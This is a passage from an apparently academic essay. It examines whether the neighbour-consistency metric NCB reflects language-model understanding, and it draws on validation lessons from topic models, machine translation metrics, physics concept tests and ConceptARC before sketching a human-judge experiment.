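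Someone who knows Lincoln's date of birth can work out that he was 51 when he won the election of 1860, or that he never met George Washington, who died in 1799. But these inferences depend on arithmetic and on knowing other dates, and someone could make the same kind of inference from anyone else's year of birth. If they show understanding, it is mostly understanding of dates and lifespans in general.

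A wrong answer means something different for a fact than for a concept. A person who defines a haiku correctly but accepts a 5-8-5 poem as one has probably misunderstood the definition or miscounted. A person who knows where Newton was born but not when he died only lacks a piece of information. NCB lowers the score in the same way whether a wrong neighbour answer reveals a contradiction or a gap in knowledge.

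One failure that Xu and colleagues report includes both a self-contradiction and a mistake that is compatible with understanding the question. They asked which single from *Moon Safari*, the debut album of the French duo AIR, was also on the soundtrack of a 1999 film. The model usually answered "Sexy Boy". When asked separately, it said that "Sexy Boy" was not on *Moon Safari*, which contradicts its first answer. It also said, wrongly, that the song did not come out before 1999. Someone could believe this and still understand everything in the original question, since a film can use a song released in the same year.

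Of NCB's questions, the logical implication ones come closest to testing whether a model can apply a concept, because their answers should follow from the target fact. A high score on the other questions mainly shows that the model has learned a lot about the subject.

The distinction between facts and concepts is not always sharp. It is a fact that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but the explanation also applies to other cases. Some of NCB's science questions may be like this. The year of an album's release also has a cause, but knowing that cause would not help anyone answer questions about other albums.

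When judges rate a model's understanding of a bare fact, they may be rating only its knowledge, since the people Wilkenfeld and colleagues tested did not clearly separate "knows that" from "understands that". A close match between NCB and ratings of understanding on such facts might therefore show only that NCB tracks how much the model seems to know. If so, NCB should predict ratings of knowledge just as well. For facts with explanations, the two ratings should differ, and NCB should then match the ratings of knowledge more closely.

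### Resistance to all evidence

A stress test gives the model a reason to change its answer and counts every change as a failure. This makes sense only if the reason is always a bad one. A model that ignored everything in its prompt except the question would get a perfect score, but it would also ignore any correction the prompt contained.

In the adversarial dialogues of Sokol and colleagues, some of the newer models kept to their position even when the user threatened to end the conversation, which the researchers describe as increased "stubbornness", along with greater skill in argument. Holding firm was the right response to those challenges, but a model could do so either because it recognises bad arguments or because it has become harder to persuade of anything.

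The evidence in NCB's stress tests may not always be bad, given the information available to the model. Some prompts attribute a false claim to "verified records". It would be quite reasonable for a person who only vaguely remembered where a railroad in Maine began to accept such a correction.

Bayes' theorem shows why the strength of the original belief matters. Suppose someone thinks one answer is 99% likely to be true and another 70% likely, then sees evidence against each that is four times as probable if the answer is false as if it is true. They should lower the first probability to about 96% and the second to about 37%, so it would be reasonable to keep the first answer and abandon the second. Low-NCB facts might be more fragile partly because the model is updating sensibly from weaker beliefs. Those facts had all passed 30 out of 30 trials, but a model can repeat an answer every time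 even if moderate evidence would change it.

### A two-sided score

A better test would also reward the model for changing its answer when it should. Let $h$ be the share of trials in which the model keeps its answer under bad evidence, and $u$ the share in which it updates correctly under good evidence. A simple two-sided score is

$$T = h + u - 1$$

The formula is the model's rate of updating under good evidence minus its rate of changing under bad evidence, so it measures how well the model distinguishes between them. It has the same form as Youden's index, which medical researchers use to evaluate diagnostic tests.

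| Model | Holds under bad evidence ($h$) | Updates under good evidence ($u$) | Two-sided score ($T$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Responsive | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always changes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary stress test measures only $h$, so it would rank the stubborn model above the responsive one. The two-sided score reverses that order. A model that changed its answer at random would also get a two-sided score of about 0.

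Xu and colleagues tested only correct answers to questions about unchanging facts, and it is hard to find good evidence against a true fact, so the trials with good evidence would need other facts, such as ones that the model gets wrong or ones that changed after its training data ended. The resulting $T$ would describe a model, or perhaps a group of similar facts, whereas NCB scores each fact. The two kinds of evidence would also need to look alike, because if only the good evidence had dates and citations, a model could score well by responding to the formatting.

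Small samples would also be a problem. With 50 trials of each kind, the responsive model's score of 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.08, so the test could distinguish that model from the stubborn model but not from a model that scored 0.55.

Even a high $T$ would not establish understanding. Someone who always trusts encyclopedias and never trusts anonymous posts would do well on many such tests without knowing anything about the subjects. The score only helps to rule out stubbornness as the explanation for a good stress-test result.

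### Benchmarks of belief revision

Some benchmarks already test both whether a model revises a conclusion when new information makes that appropriate and whether it keeps the conclusion when the information should make no difference. One is Belief-R, which Bryan Wilie and colleagues introduced in 2024. Suppose, for example, that Ann studies in the library whenever she has an essay to write, and she has one now. It seems to follow that she will be in the library. If someone adds that Ann can only study there when the library is open, the conclusion becomes uncertain.

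According to Sokol and colleagues, even large models performed near chance on these problems. They sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes failed to change them when a change was warranted. A model that was right half the time on each side would have a two-sided score of 0. The models tested were older, so the results may not apply to current ones. A newer benchmark, ReviseQA, tests belief revision in logical problems that continue over several turns.

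Both benchmarks mainly test reasoning from information supplied in the prompt. NCB tests facts learned in training, and a model could be good at revising conclusions about Ann but bad at revising what it learned about railroads. Slocum and colleagues' simulated web searches are closer to NCB in this respect, and for most types of fact they moved models towards a falsehood about as easily as towards the truth. But the two results come from different models, so they do not give a proper two-sided score.

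Understanding should also affect which belief a person gives up. When two claims conflict, someone who understands the subject will usually keep the one that explains more and question the other. Sokol and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Thorne in which models sometimes protected central claims but often treated all claims as equally open to revision. The two-sided score would not capture this difference because it records only whether the model changed its answer to the target question.

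If models score high on robustness because they are stubborn, those that best resist bad evidence should also tend to update least on good evidence. Judges' ratings should then depend on which transcripts they read, because a stubborn model would look knowledgeable when it rejected a false claim but much less so when it rejected a well-supported correction.

### Training for the score

Developers can also raise robustness directly. Xu and colleagues did this with a method called Structure-Aware Training. They chose 100 facts from their dataset that Qwen2.5 had initially got wrong, and first taught them to the model with 10,000 paraphrased questions and answers. They then made two copies of the result. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and saw only a question. The other, the student, saw the same question after a passage of text, and the researchers trained it to give the same answers as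 the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x) \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}(y \mid c, x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $c$ the added passage. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and increases the more they differ. Training reduces $\mathcal{L}$, so the student learns to answer as if the passage were not there. Some passages were ordinary web text, and a language model wrote the others based on the neighbour questions.

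The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones, training on paraphrases alone and training on questions based on supporting evidence. The table gives the results as percentages. MMLU is a broad exam-style benchmark, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems.

| Test | Original model | Paraphrases | Supporting evidence | Structure-Aware Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without pressure | 4.8 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
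| Accuracy under peer pressure | 8.2 | 20.1 | 31.0 | 58.1 |
| Accuracy under source pressure | 4.6 | 41.6 | 35.7 | 63.0 |
| Average under pressure | 6.4 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 60.6 |
| MMLU | 72.8 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 80.1 |
| GSM8K | 91.7 | 91.5 | 88.8 | 91.0 |

Structure-Aware Training raised average accuracy under pressure to 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of the two alternatives. A gap of 27 points on 100 facts is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But the student had already completed the full paraphrase training before its own training started, so some of the gain could have come from the extra training. The experiment also covered only one model.

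The training objective rewards the model for ignoring the passage, which is also what the stress tests measure. C3, the measure of how much irrelevant context changes a model's answers, is based on almost the same comparison, so it should rise as well. The model can improve on all of these measures without connecting the fact with anything else it knows. The method is named after its passages about neighbour facts, but it doesn't train the model to answer the neighbour questions.

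Apart from accuracy and the stress tests, the comparison includes no evidence of understanding. The two general benchmarks show only that the training did little damage to the model's other abilities. Xu and colleagues do not report whether NCB rose, whether the model could explain or apply the new facts, or whether it would still accept a correction. The omission of NCB is the most surprising, because they had the neighbour questions for all 100 facts. If NCB had stayed low while robustness rose, that would show that a model can do well on the stress tests without the structure that NCB is supposed to detect.

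The method would also make mistakes harder to correct. The student copies the teacher's answers whether or not they are right, and the teacher was only 92.4% accurate. Where the teacher was wrong, the student would learn to repeat the error and disregard any text that contradicted it. Xu and colleagues warn of a version of this risk in their ethics statement, where they say that someone could use the method to reinforce false information against corrective evidence.

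This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Before such training, robustness might be a fair sign of how well a model has learned a fact. Afterwards it may mostly reflect the training. To find out, a researcher could ask judges to rate explanations and applications from the same model before and after Structure-Aware Training, without telling them which were which. If robustness rose sharply but the ratings stayed the same, the score would have risen without a matching rise in the understanding that people attribute to the model. Borsboom and his co-authors' account requires this kind of test, in which the researcher changes one possible cause of the score and observes what else changes.

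Ordinary commercial training may already have a similar effect. Sokol and colleagues note that OpenAI has trained models to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with whatever the user says, and that Anthropic has described synthetic training data meant to reduce sycophancy when users push back. They argue that resistance would be more significant if it extended to kinds of pressure the training did not cover. Until researchers test that, differences in robustness between companies' models may partly reflect how each company trained its models to handle disagreement.

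## What happened when other measures were checked against people

Researchers in other fields have compared their measures with human judgement, but no one has yet done this for NCB. Their results suggest how strong a relation to expect between NCB and human judgement, and which mistakes could make it look stronger than it is.

### Topic models

A topic model is a statistical method that finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur together in a large collection of documents. In a newspaper archive, one topic might contain "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". Researchers used to compare topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents left out of its training data. They generally assumed the topics would also make sense to people.

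*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested that assumption by asking people to find the word that did not belong in a list. Each list contained a topic's five most probable words and an intruder, which was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people can pick "apple" out of a list of farm animals and pets. If the other words have nothing in common, people can only guess, so the share who find the intruder indicates how coherent the topic is.

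The researchers fitted three kinds of topic model to articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia, and had eight online workers complete each set of questions. The model that usually had the best held-out likelihood produced the topics in which people were worst at finding the intruder. A weak topic from one of the other models consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put that word in the topic.

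Human tests, like automatic scores, can have confounds, and one may explain part of this result. The model with the best likelihood allows its topics to be closely related, so an intruder taken from a neighbouring topic could fit in quite well. Chang and colleagues raise this possibility.

Researchers then turned to automatic measures of coherence. The most common one, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

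$$\text{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

Here $P(w_i)$ is the share of short stretches of text that contain the word $w_i$, and $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the share that contain both words. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words. A 2014 study found that such scores correlated with human judgements, and many researchers stopped asking people to judge topics.

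*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers that introduced topic models based on neural networks. All 40 claimed that their models produced more coherent topics, but none had checked this with people. The researchers then compared two neural models with an older one on two collections of documents. At least 15 people judged each topic, either by finding an intruder word or by rating how related the words were on a three-point scale.

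One of the neural models scored clearly higher than the other models on NPMI. People were also better at finding intruders in its topics, but they gave higher ratings to the topics of the older model. So the best model depended on which human task was used, although both tasks were meant to measure coherence. A study of NCB could have the same problem if some judges rated understanding and others predicted the model's next answer.

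Across individual topics, the correlations between the automatic scores and the average human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task, the documents and the version of the score. All were statistically significant but too weak to support using the automatic scores to choose between models. Hoyle and colleagues simulated that choice by repeatedly drawing two sets of 50 topics and testing which set was better. Between 19% and 48% of the differences that were significant on the automatic scores did not appear in the human scores. A correlation of 0.4 between NCB and ratings of understanding would also be worth reporting but would not justify using NCB in place of human judges.

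People's unfamiliarity with the words explained some of the disagreement. NPMI tends to be higher for rare words that keep appearing together. If two words each occur in 1% of stretches of text and appear together in half of those, their NPMI is 0.74. If they each occur in only 0.01% and again appear together in half of those, it is 0.86. The neural model that scored highest on NPMI produced many specialised topics, including one about the parts of warships. People said they knew most of the words about 70% of the time for that model and over 90% of the time for the other two. When the researchers removed answers from people who did not know the words, that model's human scores improved considerably, though the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

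Obscure topics scored well on NPMI but confused the judges, so familiarity made the score and the judgements agree less. With NCB, familiarity would probably make the two agree more, and researchers would have less reason to question that agreement.

The topic-model case also shows that a validation can go out of date. The 2014 study tested the models of its time, and its findings were a poor guide to later models that had much richer information about which words go together. A successful check of NCB on one generation of language models might not hold for the next, especially if developers trained the newer models to resist pressure.

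### Machine translation

Machine translation has a longer record of such checks. Since 2007, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a competition every year to find the automatic metrics that best match human ratings of translations. The best-known metric, BLEU, measures how many of the short word sequences in a translation also appear in a reference translation written by a person. For years, the organisers mainly reported the correlation between each metric's scores and the average human ratings across the competing translation systems. Correlations above 0.8 were normal for metrics that use a reference.

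Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the 2019 results and found that one or two outlying systems could be responsible for these high figures. Almost any metric gives a terrible translation system a low score, and so do people. Pearson's correlation coefficient, the one usually used, gives such a system a lot of weight, so the correlation can be high even when the metric and people disagree about the other systems. Mathur and colleagues used only the human ratings to identify outliers, based on each system's distance from the median, and calculated the correlations with and without them.

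| Metric | English–German, all 22 systems | Without 2 outliers | Gujarati–English, all 11 systems | Without 1 outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the original text instead of a reference translation, seemed to match human judgements closely on English–German, but the correlation disappeared when the two outlying systems were left out. On Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the one outlying system too highly, so leaving it out raised their correlations. Because this hides a real error, Mathur and colleagues caution against reporting only the correlations without outliers.

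A study of NCB could create the same illusion by including facts that the model does not know. If the model never answers the target question correctly, its NCB is 0, and judges who know the answer would presumably rate its understanding low. Enough such facts would produce a strong correlation even if NCB did not match the judges' ratings on any fact the model gets right. NCB is supposed to add information about the facts the model gets right, so the study should report the correlation among those facts separately.

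Correlations across only a few systems are also unreliable. On German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems that people ranked second to fifth, but for the top four, which include three of the same systems, the correlation was −1. Xu and colleagues tested NCB on four models, so a correlation between those models' average NCB and their average ratings would be almost meaningless.

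More recent results show that a metric can be good at comparing systems and still be poor at judging individual translations. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) evaluated the 2025 competition's 48 automatic metrics on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. Metrics based on large language models were the best at identifying which system was better overall, but on individual segments they did worse than three simpler metrics that compare a translation with a reference translation. One of these, chrF, just counts shared sequences of characters. The organisers found this surprising and could not fully explain it.

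Averaging can produce a gap like this, because a rater's errors on single segments may cancel out over a whole test set. Similarly, a model's average NCB could match the judges' overall opinion of the model even if its scores on individual facts don't reliably show which ones it understands. Xu and colleagues use NCB to compare facts within a model, so agreement on individual facts matters more than agreement on averages.

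The organisers also collected two human ratings of each translation for most language pairs. They could then treat one person's ratings as a metric's scores and check how well those matched the other person's ratings. The agreement between two people is a fairer target for a metric than perfect agreement, since no metric can be expected to match people much better than they match one another.

The competition still has no settled way of measuring agreement. The organisers replaced a rank correlation with Pearson's in 2014, then dropped Pearson's in 2024 in favour of measures based on how often a metric puts two translations or systems in the right order. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), the 2026 competition used a Pearson correlation of pairwise differences for individual segments. The choice of measure can change which metric ranks first, so researchers testing NCB would need to choose theirs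 before seeing the ratings to avoid reporting only the most favourable one.

### The Force Concept Inventory

Physics teachers, unlike researchers in these two fields, were trying to measure understanding. They faced much the same problem as NCB's designers, because a student can give the right answer without understanding it. In 1992, David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics. Its questions describe everyday situations and require no calculation. The wrong options are common misconceptions, such as the idea that a moving object must have a force pushing it along.

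The test's designers checked it by interviewing students about why they chose their answers. Few students who reasoned correctly picked a wrong option. More often, students picked the right option for a bad reason, which is hard to prevent when a guess has a one in five chance of being right. A high total score is therefore better evidence of understanding than any single correct answer, because luck is unlikely to last through the whole test.

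But it was still unclear what the total measured. In 1995, Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller used factor analysis to look for groups of questions that the same students tended to get right. If students had a coherent concept of force, or several distinct concepts, the questions should have grouped accordingly. Huffman and Heller found only loose groupings, and argued that the test might be measuring scattered pieces of knowledge tied to particular situations. Hestenes and his colleague Ibrahim Halloun defended the test, replying that one should not expect a tidy structure in the answers of students whose ideas are still confused.

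Both sides had a point, because loosely related answers could mean either that the test measures a coherent concept poorly or that most of the students lacked one. It is impossible to tell which from the answers alone. NCB has a similar problem, since familiarity is another possible explanation for consistent answers.

The interviews are harder to use with language models. A researcher can ask a model why it gave an answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. It can still be useful if researchers check it against the answer, as a recent study of abstract puzzles did.

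### Correct answers and unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to solve 480 test grids from ConceptARC and to state the rule they had used. ConceptARC is a set of coloured-grid puzzles similar to those in *PotARCin*, each built around one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside or above and below. The researchers compared the models' responses with answers and written rules from people in an earlier study.

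The researchers then sorted the rules into three groups. Intended rules used the concept behind the puzzle, unintended rules fitted all the examples but relied on something else, and incorrect rules did not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This happened to work on the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary codes for showing the grid as text. The rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid, although other unintended rules gave the right answer.

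The table shows how often a correct answer came with each kind of problematic rule. The models received the grids as text and could run Python code.

| Solver | Grids solved | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Rule missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

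The last three columns are shares of the correct answers. o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it stated an unintended rule for about one in five of its correct answers, compared with about one in 30 for people. This is the reverse of the potemkin cases, in which models stated a concept correctly and then misapplied it.

The comparison with people is uncertain because the rule was missing or too unclear to classify for nearly a fifth of their correct answers. If all of these rules had been unintended, the figure for people would be 22.0%, slightly higher than o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than the gap in the table.

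People also saw the puzzles as pictures, so they had no colour numbers to exploit. Beger and colleagues accept that people might have taken some of the same shortcuts if given the text version. But they mainly argue against inferring humanlike abstraction from high accuracy, and the unintended rules undermine that inference whatever people would have done.

When the models received images instead of text, accuracy understated their understanding rather than overstating it. o3 solved 29.2% of the grids but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often seemed to grasp the rule but misread the size of the grid or the position of an object. NCB could similarly underrate a model that misreads a neighbour question, as may have happened with "Emma". A judge who read the model's explanation might notice the misreading.

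The stated rule described the model's answer in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. This makes the rules useful evidence, but it does not prove that they produced the answers, because a model could reach an answer in some other way and then write a rule to fit it.

Human raters can apply categories like these fairly consistently. Four raters independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of raters agreed on about 85% of them on average. The models were less consistent in the rules they gave. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, its rule fell into the same category all three times for only 54% to 56% of the comparable grids. The overall share of each category hardly changed between runs. One explanation per fact might therefore be enough to describe a model in general, but it would be a noisy basis for deciding which particular facts the model understands.

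Testing each rule on more examples is a way to catch shortcuts that takes less work than reading the rules. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, compared with three in the original. The most accurate model tested solved an average of 63.48% of grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The researchers conclude that models struggle to solve a puzzle consistently.

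However, a model with an independent 63.48% chance of solving each grid would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. If the best result was close to 24%, the model's successes were heavily concentrated in particular puzzles. It had probably found a rule that worked for every grid in those puzzles, even if it had not found one for many of the others.

Even ten correct answers do not show that a model used the intended rule. In one of the original puzzles, Claude had to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which tends to be the colour of the shape that the others cover most. According to Beger and colleagues, this rule would have solved the puzzle's other test grids, but it would fail on similar puzzles where the bottom shape was not the sparsest. Adding more neighbour questions to NCB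 would also make a lucky score less likely, but it would not rule out memorisation.

### How often benchmark designers look for evidence

Many articles that introduce benchmarks don't report checks like these. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each article defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

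The reviewers accepted quite weak evidence, including an argument that the design captured what users want. Of the articles, 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline. A human baseline usually shows how well people do on the same task, and people can do well on a task that does not measure the intended ability. Designers therefore probably checked scores against human judgements of that ability for well below half of the benchmarks, though the review does not give a figure.

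These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers only articles with "benchmark" and a term for language models in the title or abstract, so it may have missed metrics like NCB that their designers describe in other ways.

By the review's standard, Xu and colleagues would probably count among the half that offered evidence, because they ran stress tests. They report no confidence intervals for their main results, which is also typical, since only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers separately measure anything that affects a score but is not part of what they want to test. For NCB, the obvious thing to measure is how well known each fact is.

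## Designing the experiment: items, evidence, judges and questions

An experiment on NCB needs facts with known scores, evidence of how well a model understands each fact, and people to judge that evidence. An example design for OLMo2, one of the models Xu and colleagues tested, can illustrate the choices. Nobody has run this design, and its numbers are only suggestions.

OLMo2 is well behind the best models of 2026, so the result might not carry over to them. But its developers published its training data, so a researcher can count how often a fact appears in it.

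### The claim under test

The claim should fit in one sentence. Here it could be that, among facts that OLMo2 always gets right and that are about equally well known, judges who have not seen its neighbour answers will rate its understanding of a fact higher when its NCB for that fact is higher.

Each condition removes an easy way to get a positive result. Without the first, the whole correlation could come from facts the model doesn't know, and without the second, it could come from familiarity. The third prevents the judges from working out the score themselves. A looser claim, such as "NCB reflects understanding", would be compatible with almost any data. Researchers can check whether a claim is too loose by trying to write down, before collecting any ratings, a result that would count against it.

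### Choosing the items

The worked design crosses NCB with popularity, using 300 facts with 75 in each of four cells: high NCB and popular, high NCB and obscure, low NCB and popular, and low NCB and obscure. In a random sample, most of the high-NCB facts would probably be popular and most of the low-NCB facts obscure, as in the published data. With the crossed design, if judges respond only to how well known a fact is, their ratings will differ between popular and obscure facts but not between high-NCB and low-NCB facts.

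Obscure facts with high NCB may be hard to find. If a quarter of the 215 facts in OLMo2's top 35% were obscure, there would be about 54 to choose from, enough for 50 items but not for 75.

The other 25 items in each cell can be new how and why questions. The experiment needs these because the existing dataset favours recall, and Xu and colleagues took only the "easy" questions from HotpotQA to avoid testing reasoning. Each new question should still have a short answer that is easy to check, as in "What change in the air makes water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain?" Computing NCB for a new fact takes only about 110 short answers from the model, so screening several hundred candidates is feasible.

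Popularity needs a better measure than a language model's rating from 1 to 10. For OLMo2, the researcher could count the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. Each high-NCB fact should then be paired with a low-NCB fact that has a similar count, the same subject area and the same kind of question. If the facts were only divided into popular and obscure, the high-NCB facts in the popular group could still be better known than the low-NCB ones. If the average counts still differ between the high- and low-NCB cells after matching, the researcher should replace some items before anyone rates them.

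Someone should also check the model's answers by hand. The published scoring method accepts any answer that contains the correct one or is contained in it, so "York" would count as correct for "New York". Refusals should count as failures, so that perfect self-consistency means 30 correct answers in 30 attempts.

Low NCB scores also need rechecking, because a 0 can come from one unlucky set of ten answers. Asking each neighbour question 30 times would make these scores more stable. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly would then get all 30 attempts wrong only about 4% of the time.

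### What the judges read

Showing the judges the model's neighbour answers, which the researcher already has, would make the experiment circular. A judge who counted the correct answers would roughly recompute NCB, so the ratings would follow NCB closely regardless of what the model understood.

Judges need fresh evidence instead. In the worked design, they read a packet of four answers about each fact. The table gives possible questions for a fact with an explanation and for a bare fact.

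| Evidence | Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain | The railroad originated in Belfast |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Why does this happen? | Why might a company have started a railroad there? |
| Application | Will an egg take longer to hard-boil? | A traveller rides from Burnham Junction to the other end of the line. Where does she get off? |
| Changed case | What happens at the bottom of a deep mine? | If the line had started in Bangor, would it have originated in Waldo County? |
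| Follow-up | Why does air pressure matter to a liquid? | How could someone check where the line started? |

The railroad questions are weaker evidence of understanding. The application question nearly repeats the target question, and a model that can guess why companies build railroads may still know little about this one. Judges may be able to rate only the model's knowledge on such items, so the researcher should report results for the two kinds of fact separately.

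A new question can also test the same fact as a neighbour question in different words. For example, whether the traveller will see the sea at the end of her journey depends on whether Belfast is on the coast, which is already a neighbour question. Someone who hasn't seen the model's answers should compare each packet with the neighbour questions and replace any that overlap.

The researcher could measure the effect of circular evidence by showing a separate group of judges the same packets with the neighbour answers added. If this group's ratings followed NCB much more closely than the main group's, the difference would show how much the added answers had inflated the agreement.

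The researcher should collect the application and the changed case in new conversations, because otherwise the model could copy from its own explanation. The researcher should also use the model's first answer to each question, since choosing the best of several would hide the uneven performance that judges are supposed to notice.

### Fixed transcripts or live interviews

Judges could question the model themselves, which would let them follow up on a suspicious answer. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, found some evidence that this helps. They showed 109 students transcripts from 500 conversations in which people had tried to work out whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The original questioners had been right 64.8% of the time, but the students were right only 48.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

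The two groups came from different populations, so reading instead of asking may not explain the whole gap. However, the students recognised people and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, about as well as the questioners did, and did worse only on the language models. Live questions may therefore be especially useful for judging these models, although telling a model from a person is a different task from judging the model's understanding.

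The main problem with live interviews is that every judge sees different evidence. If two judges disagreed about whether the model understood a fact, the researcher could not tell whether they had applied different standards or had different conversations. A reasonable compromise is for one person who knows the subject to read the model's explanation and ask the follow-up question, and for all the judges to then read the same transcript.

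The interviewer should not know the fact's NCB and should ask exactly one question. Rathi and colleagues found that students were less accurate on longer transcripts, possibly because the original questioners could stop once they were confident, so the shortest conversations held the clearest evidence. More questions would not necessarily help, since Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, found no simple relation between conversation length and how accurately people or language models identified the human.

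The students also became more accurate as they read more transcripts, even though nobody told them whether they were right. Each judge should read the packets in a different random order so that this learning does not favour one cell.

### Choosing the judges

Who should judge depends on whose idea of understanding the claim is about. Lay people resemble most users of these models and are easy to recruit, but they may be poor at telling a good explanation from a bad one that sounds good. Subject experts are more likely to notice the difference, but they may be too strict about harmless simplifications, and no one is an expert on all the subjects. If the 300 facts were divided evenly among four subject areas, each area would need its own 12 or 13 experts.

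Teachers have the most practice at judging understanding from a few answers, but their experience is with students. The potemkin experiments suggest that they might therefore trust a model too much when it defines a concept well.

The worked design uses lay people and experts, and analyses their ratings separately. A researcher who can recruit only one group should probably choose experts. If lay ratings showed no relation to NCB, it would be hard to tell whether the metric or the judges had failed.

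With 300 items, five ratings per item make 1,500 ratings for each group, which 50 judges can provide by rating 30 items each. The number of items needed depends on how small a difference the analysis has to detect. This workload is realistic. Rathi and colleagues' students read 50 transcripts each, and for *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 people assessed an average of 90 pieces of writing feedback each, taking a median of 82.3 seconds per piece. A packet of four answers might take three minutes, so 30 packets would take an hour and a half, preferably split into two sessions.

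The design would be larger than most human evaluations in the field. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 computational linguistics papers in which people evaluated long passages of generated text. Among the papers that reported these numbers, the medians were three judges and 170 samples. None of the 284 papers chose its sample size with a power analysis, which estimates how much data a study needs.

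### Why LLM judges cannot replace people

The claim is about how people judge understanding, so an LLM judge's rating would only be a prediction of a human's. LLM judges could rate all 300 packets quickly and at little cost, but the researcher would still need human ratings to check those predictions.

LLM judges also appear to react to irrelevant parts of the prompt. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had language models answer questions again after seeing responses from six invented people. LLM judges then rated each final answer twice, once with the six responses visible and once without. Since the answer was the same both times, any systematic change in the ratings came from the judge.

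On questions about common misconceptions, one of the six judges tended to give higher ratings when the invented people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Four did the opposite, and the other judge's ratings barely changed. Averaging the ratings would have hidden much of this difference between judges. Even without the added responses, the four judges that rated all the material agreed poorly, scoring 0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

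The judges also had trouble with answers that the researchers knew to be correct, giving them a 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when the prompt included the correct answer. Many how and why questions have no single correct text to include.

These four judges were small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the best models of 2026 might do better. But stronger models can also be misled by style. In Hager and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 read pairs of conversations, one with a human and one with a language model, and had to identify the one with the human. It was correct 95.8% of the time when the language model had no assigned personality, but only 59.0% of the time when the language model was given the personality of a college student in its instructions.

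An LLM judge can also be better than people at a task and still be a poor substitute for them. In *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 was much better than people at telling its own answers from human ones, and it relied more heavily on punctuation and redundancy. If the aim is to record what people think, a judge that detects more than they do and weighs cues differently will give the wrong answer.

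LLMs could still help with clerical work, such as flagging packets that overlap with neighbour questions. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an LLM to extract details of research methods from papers. Its labels agreed with the final human-checked labels about as well as two people's independent labels agreed with each other.

### People among the respondents

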